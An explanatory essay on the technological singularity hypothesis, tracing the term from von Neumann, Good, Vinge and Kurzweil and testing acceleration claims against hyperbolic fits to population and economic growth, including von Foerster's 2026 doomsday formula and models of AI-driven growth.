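# The technological singularity hypothesis: the claim of a break in evolution and history, and the assumption that it will be good

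## What "the singularity" means and what it claims

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change breaks with the earlier pattern of history. Most writers who expect one tie it to superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Some think engineers will build that mind as a machine, while others think people will extend their own brains until they become superintelligent themselves. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) doesn't choose between these routes and describes an event or phase that will radically change human civilization.

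The idea of the singularity is nearly seventy years old, and the word now has several meanings. Someone who expects the singularity may mean a fairly modest claim about growth rates or a very large one about the future of life. Evidence for the modest claim does little to support the large one, so it helps to know which one they mean.

### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of the term is secondhand. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long obituary for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, he recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gave the conversation only one sentence, with no date and no mention of thinking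 machines. It follows a remark of von Neumann's that people might one day lose their curiosity about science. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply growing to infinity. Ulam does not record whether von Neumann meant the phrase that precisely.

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth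 century.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated the date of the singularity from when hardware would match the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that supercomputers would have human-level intelligence by 2010; ten years later he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040. His method depends on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute so much that the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion.

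That account of the workshop comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the machines Good had described. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short piece Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, though he later remembered first using the term on a panel in 1982. In the *Omni* piece, he complained partly that he could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless he put a nuclear war in between to slow things down. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. Von Neumann seemed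 to him to have been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Singularity is Near* (2005), he predicted that technology's growth would look "essentially vertical" before the middle of this century. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the forecasting group AI Impacts, he picks the 2040s because he expects the computing capacity produced each year by then to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He rules out the early 2030s because he thinks intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. He kept the date of 2045 in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity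 Is Nearer*.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | Before the end of the twentieth century |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers | By 2010 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI | By 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, as a threshold in computing capacity | The 2040s |
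| Kurzweil, 2024 | AI above human level, then the singularity | By 2030, then by 2045 |

Good's date and Moravec's first date both passed without such a machine. Vinge's range ends in 2030. The rows are hard to compare because they give dates for different events. Vinge would count the first mind smarter than a human as the trigger, while Kurzweil expects AI to pass human level about fifteen years before what he calls the singularity.

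### Four senses of one word

The most literal sense is mathematical. Some growth formulas give an infinite value on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. For instance, 1 divided by the number of years left until 2050 is 0.1 in 2040, 1 in 2049, 10 about five weeks before 2050, and undefined when 2050 arrives. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and noted that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. Kurzweil, for example, writes that growth rates will stay finite. Sandberg also complained that the name leads critics to dismiss the subject as unphysical. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that he had borrowed the word for a place where "some regularity property is lost", and that nothing there has to become infinite.

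Vinge used "singularity" to mean a horizon past which nobody can predict. "Things are completely unknowable beyond that point", he said in a 1995 remark that Elon University preserves. He liked to compare it to a black hole, a comparison that conflates the black hole's centre with its event horizon. At the centre, physicists' equations give infinite values and stop meaning anything. The event horizon, well outside the centre, is a boundary that hides everything within it from observers outside. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, uses both. The centre stands for intelligence so great that the usual measures of it fail, and the event horizon stands for the inability of people before the singularity to foresee what comes after.

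The third sense, Good's intelligence explosion, differs from the others in describing a cause: minds improve minds, which then make further improvements. The fourth sense is steady acceleration, which Kurzweil's curves illustrate and which doesn't require any single event.

Sandberg's longer list includes a few authors who use "the singularity" to mean the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve. They expect the levelling-off that others cite as proof that no singularity will come. Writers also differ on how fast the singularity would happen. Vinge distinguishes a soft takeoff, which lasts years and may have no agreed beginning or end, from a hard takeoff that might be over in less than a hundred hours.

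### Whether the senses fit together

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, sorted the field into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. He gave each a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims, which support one another, are that technology speeds up its own development, that minds better than ours would make the future very strange, and that better minds would be good at making better minds. The strong claims conflict. Strong Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say with fair precision when each invention will arrive. The strong Event Horizon claim is that the future after a superhuman mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind as smart could know what it would do. The strong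 Intelligence Explosion claim is that progress will outpace the old curve once its speed depends on transistors instead of neurons. Extending today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, therefore contradicts the strong claims of the last two schools.

The conflict arises only for people who extend the hardware trend past the singularity. Vinge used that trend to date the singularity and called everything after it unknowable, which is consistent because he stopped extrapolating there. The strong Event Horizon claim, that what follows is "absolutely unpredictable", also goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can predict its next move without playing at its level, but a weak player can predict very well that it will win. People can therefore be reasonably confident about a result without knowing the steps that lead to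 it.

Yudkowsky found contradictions between accounts of the singularity, but Eden looked for what they had in common. After several years of conferences and an edited volume, he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the mid-twenty-first century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The list is useful mostly because it shows which claims a person can reject. According to Eden, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts that the evolution of complex systems speeds up and even that superintelligence may be the next leap. But he rejects the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale.

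A model in Sandberg's survey suggests that not every account of the singularity involves acceleration. In this model, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. If the weakest human performance is 90 points on some scale and the best is 100, machines that start at 0 and gain 2 points a year spend forty-five years below the human range, where few people notice their progress, and then cross all of it in five. The crossing would feel like an explosion and could end human dominance, even though the machines improved at a constant rate.

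*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, uses a stricter formulation from the same group of scholars. A singularity hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The choice of quantity matters because one could grow quickly while another grows slowly. Good's is intelligence, Kurzweil's is often computation per dollar, and Chaisson's is the rate at which energy flows through each gram of a system.

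### Four claims, and what would test them

For weighing evidence, it is more useful to divide the subject by what a proponent has to establish. There are four claims.

- The *acceleration claim* is that technological change is getting faster and will go on doing so.
- The *break claim* is that this change will depart from the earlier pattern of history and not merely continue it.
- The *evolutionary claim* is that the break will be one in the evolution of life, and not only in human affairs.
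- The *benefit claim* is that the outcome will be good for people.

Each of the first three claims adds to the one before, making it stronger. The benefit claim is separate, since the future could be good without a singularity, but anyone who promises a good singularity has to defend it as well as the other three. None of the four follows from the one above it, and two familiar episodes show why.

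The claim of a break means little until someone names the quantity that breaks. After Gutenberg began printing in the mid-fifteenth century, copying a book took a small fraction of the labour it had taken a scribe, and ideas travelled faster. This acceleration brought a break in the number of books within a lifetime, but not in incomes. Most Europeans in 1550 still farmed much as their great-grandparents had, and were not much richer.

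Accelerating change also does not logically imply a break in history. If change has been speeding up for centuries, further acceleration continues the old pattern. An exponential curve has no "knee", Kurzweil's term for the point at which the trend becomes noticeable. It grows at a constant percentage rate, so it has the same shape all along its length, and where it appears to bend depends on the chart's scale. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he writes that the changes will *appear* to rupture history from the standpoint of unenhanced humans.

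Evidence for the acceleration claim would be a quantity, chosen in advance, whose percentage growth rate holds steady or rises over a long period. A falling percentage rate would count against it. People often confuse growth in amounts with growth in percentages. Something that grows 3 per cent a year adds 3 units when it stands at 100 and 30 when it stands at 1,000, so its growth is speeding up in units but steady in percentage terms. Vinge suggested other signs of failure, such as hardware curves that level off and large software projects that collapse. He also proposed a mock law in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Under that law, ten doublings of hardware effectiveness, about a thousandfold improvement, would improve software by only ten equal steps, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress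 in software.

A stricter test is needed for the claim of a break, which is to fit the earlier pattern, project it forward, and check whether later data leave the projected range and stay outside it. Data that land on the old curve count against a break, however fast the change feels. Steady acceleration without a break would also produce most of the symptoms that Vinge listed in 1993. He expected automation to move into higher and higher jobs, and he thought radical ideas now took about eighteen months to become commonplace, where they had once taken decades (he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age). A better sign of his horizon would be a measured collapse in the accuracy of short-range forecasts by people with good records.

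The Industrial Revolution passes this test. Income per person, which had barely risen from one century to the next, began to grow by around one per cent a year or more, first in Britain, and it kept growing. Few historians would call this a continuation of what came before. But it was not a break in the evolution of life, because steam engines did not reproduce and people still inherited their bodies as their ancestors had.

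Judging the evolutionary claim requires knowing how natural selection works. Natural selection is the change that follows when things that copy themselves vary, pass on their variations, and differ in how many copies they leave. In a lawn, for example, some dandelions grow taller flower stalks than others, and seedlings tend to resemble the parent plant. The mower cuts the tall plants' flowers off before they can seed, so the short plants leave more offspring. After enough summers, most of the dandelions flower below the blade, without anyone having planned it. All three conditions are necessary, because the lawn would not change this way if all the stalks were the same height, if height were not inherited, or if the mower missed every plant.

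Vinge's favourite comparison was with evolution. Animals solve new problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to run such experiments faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. This argument from analogy is about speed, and a very fast problem-solver might still be a tool that people design, copy and switch off, as they did with looms. If highly capable AI remained such a tool for decades, that would count against the evolutionary claim. Evidence for the claim would be AI systems that copy themselves with inherited variation and that people no longer select, or a lasting change in how living things are organised or pass on information.

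An evolutionary break also does not have to be good for anyone in particular. The printing press and the Industrial Revolution are not direct evidence on this point, since neither was such a break, but the Industrial Revolution does show that whether a change is "good for people" depends on which people and when. Britain's early factory workers, many of them children, worked long hours for wages that lagged well behind the growth in output, while their descendants became far richer than any earlier generation. The closest precedent for a change on the evolutionary scale is again Vinge's, the rise of humans among the animals. It went well for humans and badly for a great many other species, and in his comparison people are now in the animals' position.

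Eden found that the literature describes two kinds of singularity. The kind that begins with artificial minds is often dystopian, while the kind in which people merge with their technology is usually utopian, with an end to disease, ageing and hunger. Both involve acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, so those features alone cannot make the outcome good.

Evidence for the benefit claim would be that most people live longer, healthier lives with higher incomes and more freedom, both during and after the change, and that they can still alter course. Gains that went only to a few, or that people could no longer defend, would count against it. Nearly all of this evidence would arrive too late to guide a decision. Before the event, there are only arguments and partial signs, such as how well people control the systems they already have. Anyone who accepts the strong form of Vinge's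 horizon, that nobody can know anything about what lies beyond it, cannot use even those to predict benefit or ruin.

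## Population and economic growth curves that reach infinity on a date

World population and world output have longer records than almost any other measure a forecaster could use, so they are a natural test of the acceleration claim. For most of the last few thousand years, both seem to have grown by a rising percentage each year. Some formulas that fit this growth reach infinity on a definite date, and several of these dates fall in the first half of this century, including 13 November 2026.

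### Three kinds of growth

In the table below, N is the size of whatever is growing, t is the year, and dN/dt is the amount added per year at that moment. The other letters are constants.

| Growth | Rule | Formula | Percentage growth rate | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dN/dt = rN | N = N₀e^(rt) | Constant at r | Finite on every date |
| Logistic | dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M) | N = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − h))) | Falls from r towards zero | Levels off at the limit M |
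| Hyperbolic | dN/dt = kN² | N = C/(T − t) | kN, so it rises with size | Infinite at the date T |

A population that grows exponentially at 2 per cent a year doubles every 35 years for as long as the growth lasts. Logistic growth looks the same at first. When a population stands at 1 per cent of its limit M, it still grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate, a difference that no census could detect. A forecaster with only the early data therefore can't tell whether there is a ceiling. (The constant h is the date when the population reaches half of M.)

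Under the hyperbolic rule, dN/dt = kN², a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at a rate of −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −k. So 1/N falls at a constant rate and reaches zero on some date T, when N becomes infinite. Before that date, 1/N = k(T − t), so N = C/(T − t), where C = 1/k.

For example, if C is 200 billion, the population is 1 billion at 200 years before T, 2 billion at 100 years, 4 billion at 50 years and 8 billion at 25 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into the 200 years because 100 + 50 + 25 and so on adds up to 200.

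The square in the rule isn't essential. If dN/dt = kN^(1+b), any b above zero gives an infinity on a finite date, and a small b only postpones it. At b = 0, growth is exponential and there is no infinity. Whether the curve reaches infinity on a date therefore depends on whether the percentage growth rate rises with size, even slightly.

Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains this pattern of population growth by pointing to humans' ability to think, which bacteria in a dish lack. The full argument has two steps. First, more people make more inventions, and one person's use of an invention doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so a population twice the size should improve its technology at twice the percentage rate. Second, in a farming society near subsistence, better technology mostly feeds more people and does little to make them richer, so population grows as fast as technology does.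 The percentage growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, which is the rule dN/dt = kN².

### The formula behind 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began from the usual assumption in biology that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. They suggested that people are different because they can communicate, and so can form coalitions until the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play that game better.

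To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve by least squares:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. The exponent is close enough to 1 that the curve is almost the plain hyperbola C/(T − t). The fitted date had an error of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the decimal 0.87 in the date points to mid-November, where von Foerster found a Friday the thirteenth that was also his birthday.

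Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon, using the evidence of their own times, could have predicted the date when the curve reaches infinity to within 300, 110 and 30 years respectively. For fun, they ran the curve backwards and found that the population would have been one person about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

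Here are the formula's values for 1 January of each year, in billions, next to rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years after 1960, the world had more people than the formula gave. In 1962, the public health expert Harold Dorn had predicted that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time. Twenty-five years later, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* subtitled "Still Ahead of Schedule" (Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*).

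But Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the percentage growth rate had peaked long before, in the 1960s, just as the formula was published. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have been 2.1 per cent in 1980, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rates were about 1.8, 1.3 and 1 per cent. The failure was visible in the growth rate by around 1980, but the population didn't fall below the curve until the mid-1990s because it had started above it.

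The world had about 8.3 billion people when the date passed last month, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Even with the predicted date of infinite population moved to the end of its error bound, 5.5 years later in 2032, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

The second link in the argument, from greater wealth to more births, had failed. Technology did keep most people fed, as von Foerster and his colleagues had expected, but as people grew richer and got access to contraception, they chose to have fewer children.

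Commentators still disagree about whether the forecast was serious. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who wrote in *Science* in October that the equation's failure is a "cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that this misses the joke. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had talked to him about the article, says von Foerster wanted to show that past trends mislead when a system can regulate itself, and that people should limit births on purpose before the planet's limits did it for them. The 1960 article does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for controlling births.

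The historian Alan MacEachern has been through von Foerster's archive and doesn't think it settles what von Foerster intended. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) reports that the deadpan style fooled even von Foerster, who wrote a withering rebuttal to a reader's letter and had to revise it hurriedly when he learned the letter was a joke. What he intended with the article hardly matters for testing the acceleration claim. The fit was real, with published constants, and the article's subtitle states only that population will approach infinity *if* it goes on growing as before, which it did not.

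### Refitting the curve with later data

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko plotted 1/N against time, where N is the human population, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbola becomes a falling straight line on this plot, so departures from it are easy to see. From 1700 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, very near the date predicted in 1960. After 2000 the points bend away from the line.

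Yakovenko found no single curve that fits the whole of history. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially and took nearly three thousand years to triple. Growth then sped up gradually until about 1700. Had it stayed on that path, Earth would have only 0.8 billion people today, and the curve would reach infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700, growth suddenly became about four times faster, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

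Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, disagrees. He fits one hyperbola to world population from the first century to about 1950 and argues that growth followed it through the Industrial Revolution without suddenly accelerating. If he is right, the Industrial Revolution continued an old pattern of population growth and was not the break that Yakovenko describes. On Yakovenko's account, a forecaster in 1690 with perfect data would have put the date of infinite population eleven centuries too late.

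The early figures support Yakovenko. Nielsen fitted his hyperbola to data compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison, but it gives about 115 million people for the year 1, roughly half Maddison's figure. A hyperbola steep enough to fit the industrial era gives too few people in antiquity. However, nobody counted the world's population then, and published estimates for the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million.

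Yakovenko also forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. Since population can't be infinite, he replaces T − t in the formula with the square root of (T − t)² + 32², which never reaches zero, so the curve peaks instead of going to infinity. He argues that something like this had to happen, because a population can hardly transform itself on a timescale shorter than a human life.

The argument for some slowdown is reasonable, but the forecast looks weak. World population has already reached the predicted maximum, or passed it by the United Nations' count, and is still growing by about 70 million a year. The formula is also symmetrical in time, so the rapid rise before 2030 must be followed by an equally rapid fall, to 5.8 billion by 2062. Population would have to shrink by an average of 75 million a year, whereas there are now about 130 million births and a little over 60 million deaths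 annually. The symmetry comes from the choice of formula, and no evidence about births or deaths supports it. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak in the mid-2080s.

### From people to output

Once births stopped following technology, population could no longer show whether technology was speeding up. Economic output still might.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer turned the argument that more people produce more inventions into a model of population and economic growth. He tested it on population estimates going back a million years. Over most of that time, the population growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of people. The model also allows for the later fall in the growth rate, because families in it have fewer children once incomes are high enough.

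Kremer's second test doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had nearly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches the theory's prediction, but five regions make a small sample, and they also differed in other ways that matter for farming, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

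The record of output is much less reliable than these long series suggest. Nobody measured world output in the year 1000. Economists mostly reconstruct it by multiplying an estimate of population by an income close to subsistence, so the early output figures largely repeat the population figures. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argued partly on these grounds that the evidence for a long hyperbolic trend in output is weak. Nielsen also fitted a hyperbola to Maddison's output figures. With his constants, the curve reaches infinity in about 1979, and he dates the economy's departure from it to around 1950.

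The economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to the same kind of data. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he described history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. In later writing he used about 15 years for the modern economy, which is closer to observed growth. The jump to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the jump to industry made it about 140 times faster. Another jump of either size from a 6.3-year doubling time would make output double every nine to sixteen days.

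Hanson's curve never reaches infinity, but it supports the claim of a break better than a hyperbola does, because a new growth mode would depart from the old pattern. However, his evidence is just two earlier jumps, which he said only weakly suggest a third.

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, questions the size of the jump in growth during the Industrial Revolution. Income per person in the United Kingdom grew by about 0.07 per cent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 per cent a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly fifteen times faster. But Clancy points out that the early average was tiny compared with normal year-to-year variation, so single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common before the Industrial Revolution, though they are much rarer now. An acceleration of similar size relative to normal variation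 would lift growth in the richest economies today to about 2.8 per cent a year.

That is a useful correction to the argument that growth could easily rise fifteenfold again because it has done so before. I'm wary of the 2.8 per cent figure, though.

Much of the variation in medieval incomes came from good and bad harvests, and it's hard to see why those harvests would help predict how far machines can raise growth now.

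David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modeled the ups and downs in growth directly. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted a stochastic model, one with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. A favorable shock in one century also speeds up growth in the next, so the model produces a range of possible histories, where a plain hyperbola produces one. In half of the simulated futures, output reached infinity by 2047. But growth since about 1970 has been near the bottom of the range that the model would have predicted from earlier data. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, not as a forecast, and showed that adding exhaustible natural resources makes a collapse possible too.

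### The slowdown

On Maddison's figures, world output grew by nearly 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973. In its January 2026 update, the International Monetary Fund estimated growth of 3.3 per cent for 2025 and forecast the same for 2026. At that pace, output doubles every 21 years. This is very fast compared with any century before the twentieth, but the percentage rate has fallen since the post-war decades. If output had followed a hyperbola, the rate would have risen steeply.

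Robert Gordon argues that the fast decades were the exception. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculated that output per hour in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. His explanation is that electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed nearly every part of life, and could do so only once. Computers brought a second, smaller burst of growth around 2000 that lasted about ten years. The productivity figures are strong evidence that computing can advance quickly without the whole economy growing at a similar pace, but weaker evidence about inventions that nobody has made yet.

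In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity. His tests depend on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, businesses use more of it as it gets cheaper, and growth keeps accelerating. If the other inputs remain essential, computing ends up as a small part of total costs, and the slower growth of those inputs limits economic growth.

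Two of Nordhaus's tests passed. Capital was taking a rising share of national income, and computers and software made up a rising share of capital. Both trends were so slow that extrapolating them put the singularity roughly a century away. The other tests failed: productivity and wage growth were not accelerating, the stock of capital was not growing faster than output, the prices of capital goods were not falling at an accelerating rate, and consumers were not shifting their spending towards information goods as the theory requires. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the recent advances in AI, so the tests would be worth repeating.

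### Whether AI could restore the feedback

The population loop failed because extra wealth stopped leading to more people, and therefore to more inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers, who wouldn't have to be born and grow up first.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In a simplified version, technology improves at the rate dA/dt = R × A^p, where A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. The exponent p is above zero if past discoveries make new ones easier, and below zero if they make new ones harder. With a fixed number of human researchers and p below 1, the percentage growth rate of technology falls over time. If machines do the research instead, the economy spends a constant share of its output on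 them, and output is proportional to A, then R is also proportional to A and the rule becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(1+p). This is the general hyperbolic rule from earlier with p in place of b, so A reaches infinity on a finite date for any p above zero.

The best-known evidence indicates that p is not above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the historical pace of progress in computer chips took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every thirteen years. If p is that low, machine researchers alone would not produce an explosion in the simplified model.

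The answer changes if machines can do all the other work as well. Output could then go into building more machines, which would produce more output and do more research. In that case growth can run away even though each new idea is harder to find than the last. So the economists' case is strongest for complete automation, and much weaker for the automation of research alone. (AI research that speeds up AI itself is a separate and possibly faster loop.)

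Automation runs into bottlenecks unless it is complete. Suppose a research project needs a month of analysis and then a month of laboratory work. If AI cuts the analysis time to zero, the project still takes a month, and further improvement in AI's analysis won't make it any faster. Clinical trials, construction and growing crops may all remain bottlenecks for a long time. Robots could remove some of them, but nobody knows how many or how soon.

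If AI restores the feedback, world economic growth should rise for years in a row and pass the 5 per cent rate of the post-war boom. Growth is now 3.3 per cent and hasn't started to rise.

### What an infinity in a fitted curve can show

The fits in this table use much the same history, and their infinities are more than a thousand years apart.

| Fit | Data | Date of the infinity |
|---|---|---|
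| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, first century to 1958 | 2026 |
| Yakovenko | Population before 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | Population since 1700 | 2030 |
| Nielsen | Population since the first century | About 2045 |
| Nielsen | Output since the first century | About 1979 |
| Roodman | Output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 (median) |

The same data can fit different dates, because in the formula C/(T − t)^a, a later date T fits nearly as well if the exponent a is larger. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve, and shows a reasonable fit with an infinity around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. The error of 5.5 years in the 1960 article was therefore much too small, because it covered the scatter of the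 data around one formula but not the chance that the formula was wrong.

An infinity in a fitted curve still has some value as evidence. Yakovenko compares it with the behavior of certain crystals. As they approach a critical temperature, their response to an electric field rises along a hyperbola that would be infinite at that temperature. The measured response stays finite, but the crystal does change its state there. Similarly, a good hyperbolic fit to past growth is a reason to think that the growth feeds on itself and can't continue in the same form up to the fitted date.

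The curve can't be used to predict what will end the trend, because the formula includes none of the possible causes. A famine, a new source of energy or a fall in the birth rate would each have kept the population from reaching infinity in 2026. In fact, the birth rate fell, which ended the trend about sixty years before that date.

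## Lists of milestones and the law of accelerating returns

Population and economic output can't measure change before there were people. Anyone who thinks change has been speeding up since life began needs a measure that applies to both bacteria and computers. The usual choice is a list of milestones, such as the first complex cells, the first stone tools and the first printed books. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades, which Kurzweil explains by a single law, the law of accelerating returns.

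### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution works through feedback, using the methods produced in one stage to create the next. DNA gave early life a reliable record of what had worked. The body plans of the Cambrian explosion, over 500 million years ago, gave later animals a frame in which brains could develop. Engineers now use computers to design better computers. More capable methods work faster, so each stage takes less time than the one before it. Kurzweil sees technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution.

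As computers became more useful, companies also spent more on improving them, so the growth rate itself should grow. In Kurzweil's model, V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = cW, which gives exponential growth. He then adds spending, N, which grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = cNW. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now cN, which rises exponentially. The result is double exponential growth, which eventually exceeds any exponential but is still finite on every date.

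Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, so none can sustain exponential growth on its own. But he argues that when one method nears its limit, inventors find another, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. Computing had gone through five methods by 2001 (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits), and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

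Critics object that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits in a new habitat exhaust their food. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on its own growing order and the variety of its surroundings, and that neither runs out. He grants that matter and energy limit computing, but doesn't expect it to come near that limit this century.

Past replacements don't guarantee that the next method will be ready on time, and the law can be tested against computing since 2001. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, computing power per dollar doubles about every 14 months in 2000 and every 11 months in 2023. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found that for graphics chips it doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Growth was still exponential but slower than in the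 1990s, whereas under Kurzweil's law it should have been faster. AI companies have made up much of the difference by spending far more on computing.

### Six epochs and a straight line

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil divides evolution into six epochs according to where information is stored. Atoms hold it in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third, and the designs of hardware and software in the fourth. The singularity begins in the fifth, when human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads until it fills the matter and energy of the universe. The first four epochs describe the past and the last two are forecasts, but numbering them in one sequence makes the forecasts look like part of the historical record.

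Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots milestones by how many years ago they happened (horizontal axis) and how many years passed before the next one (vertical axis). Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. Complex cells appeared two billion years after life began, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil interprets as continual acceleration that runs smoothly from biology into technology.

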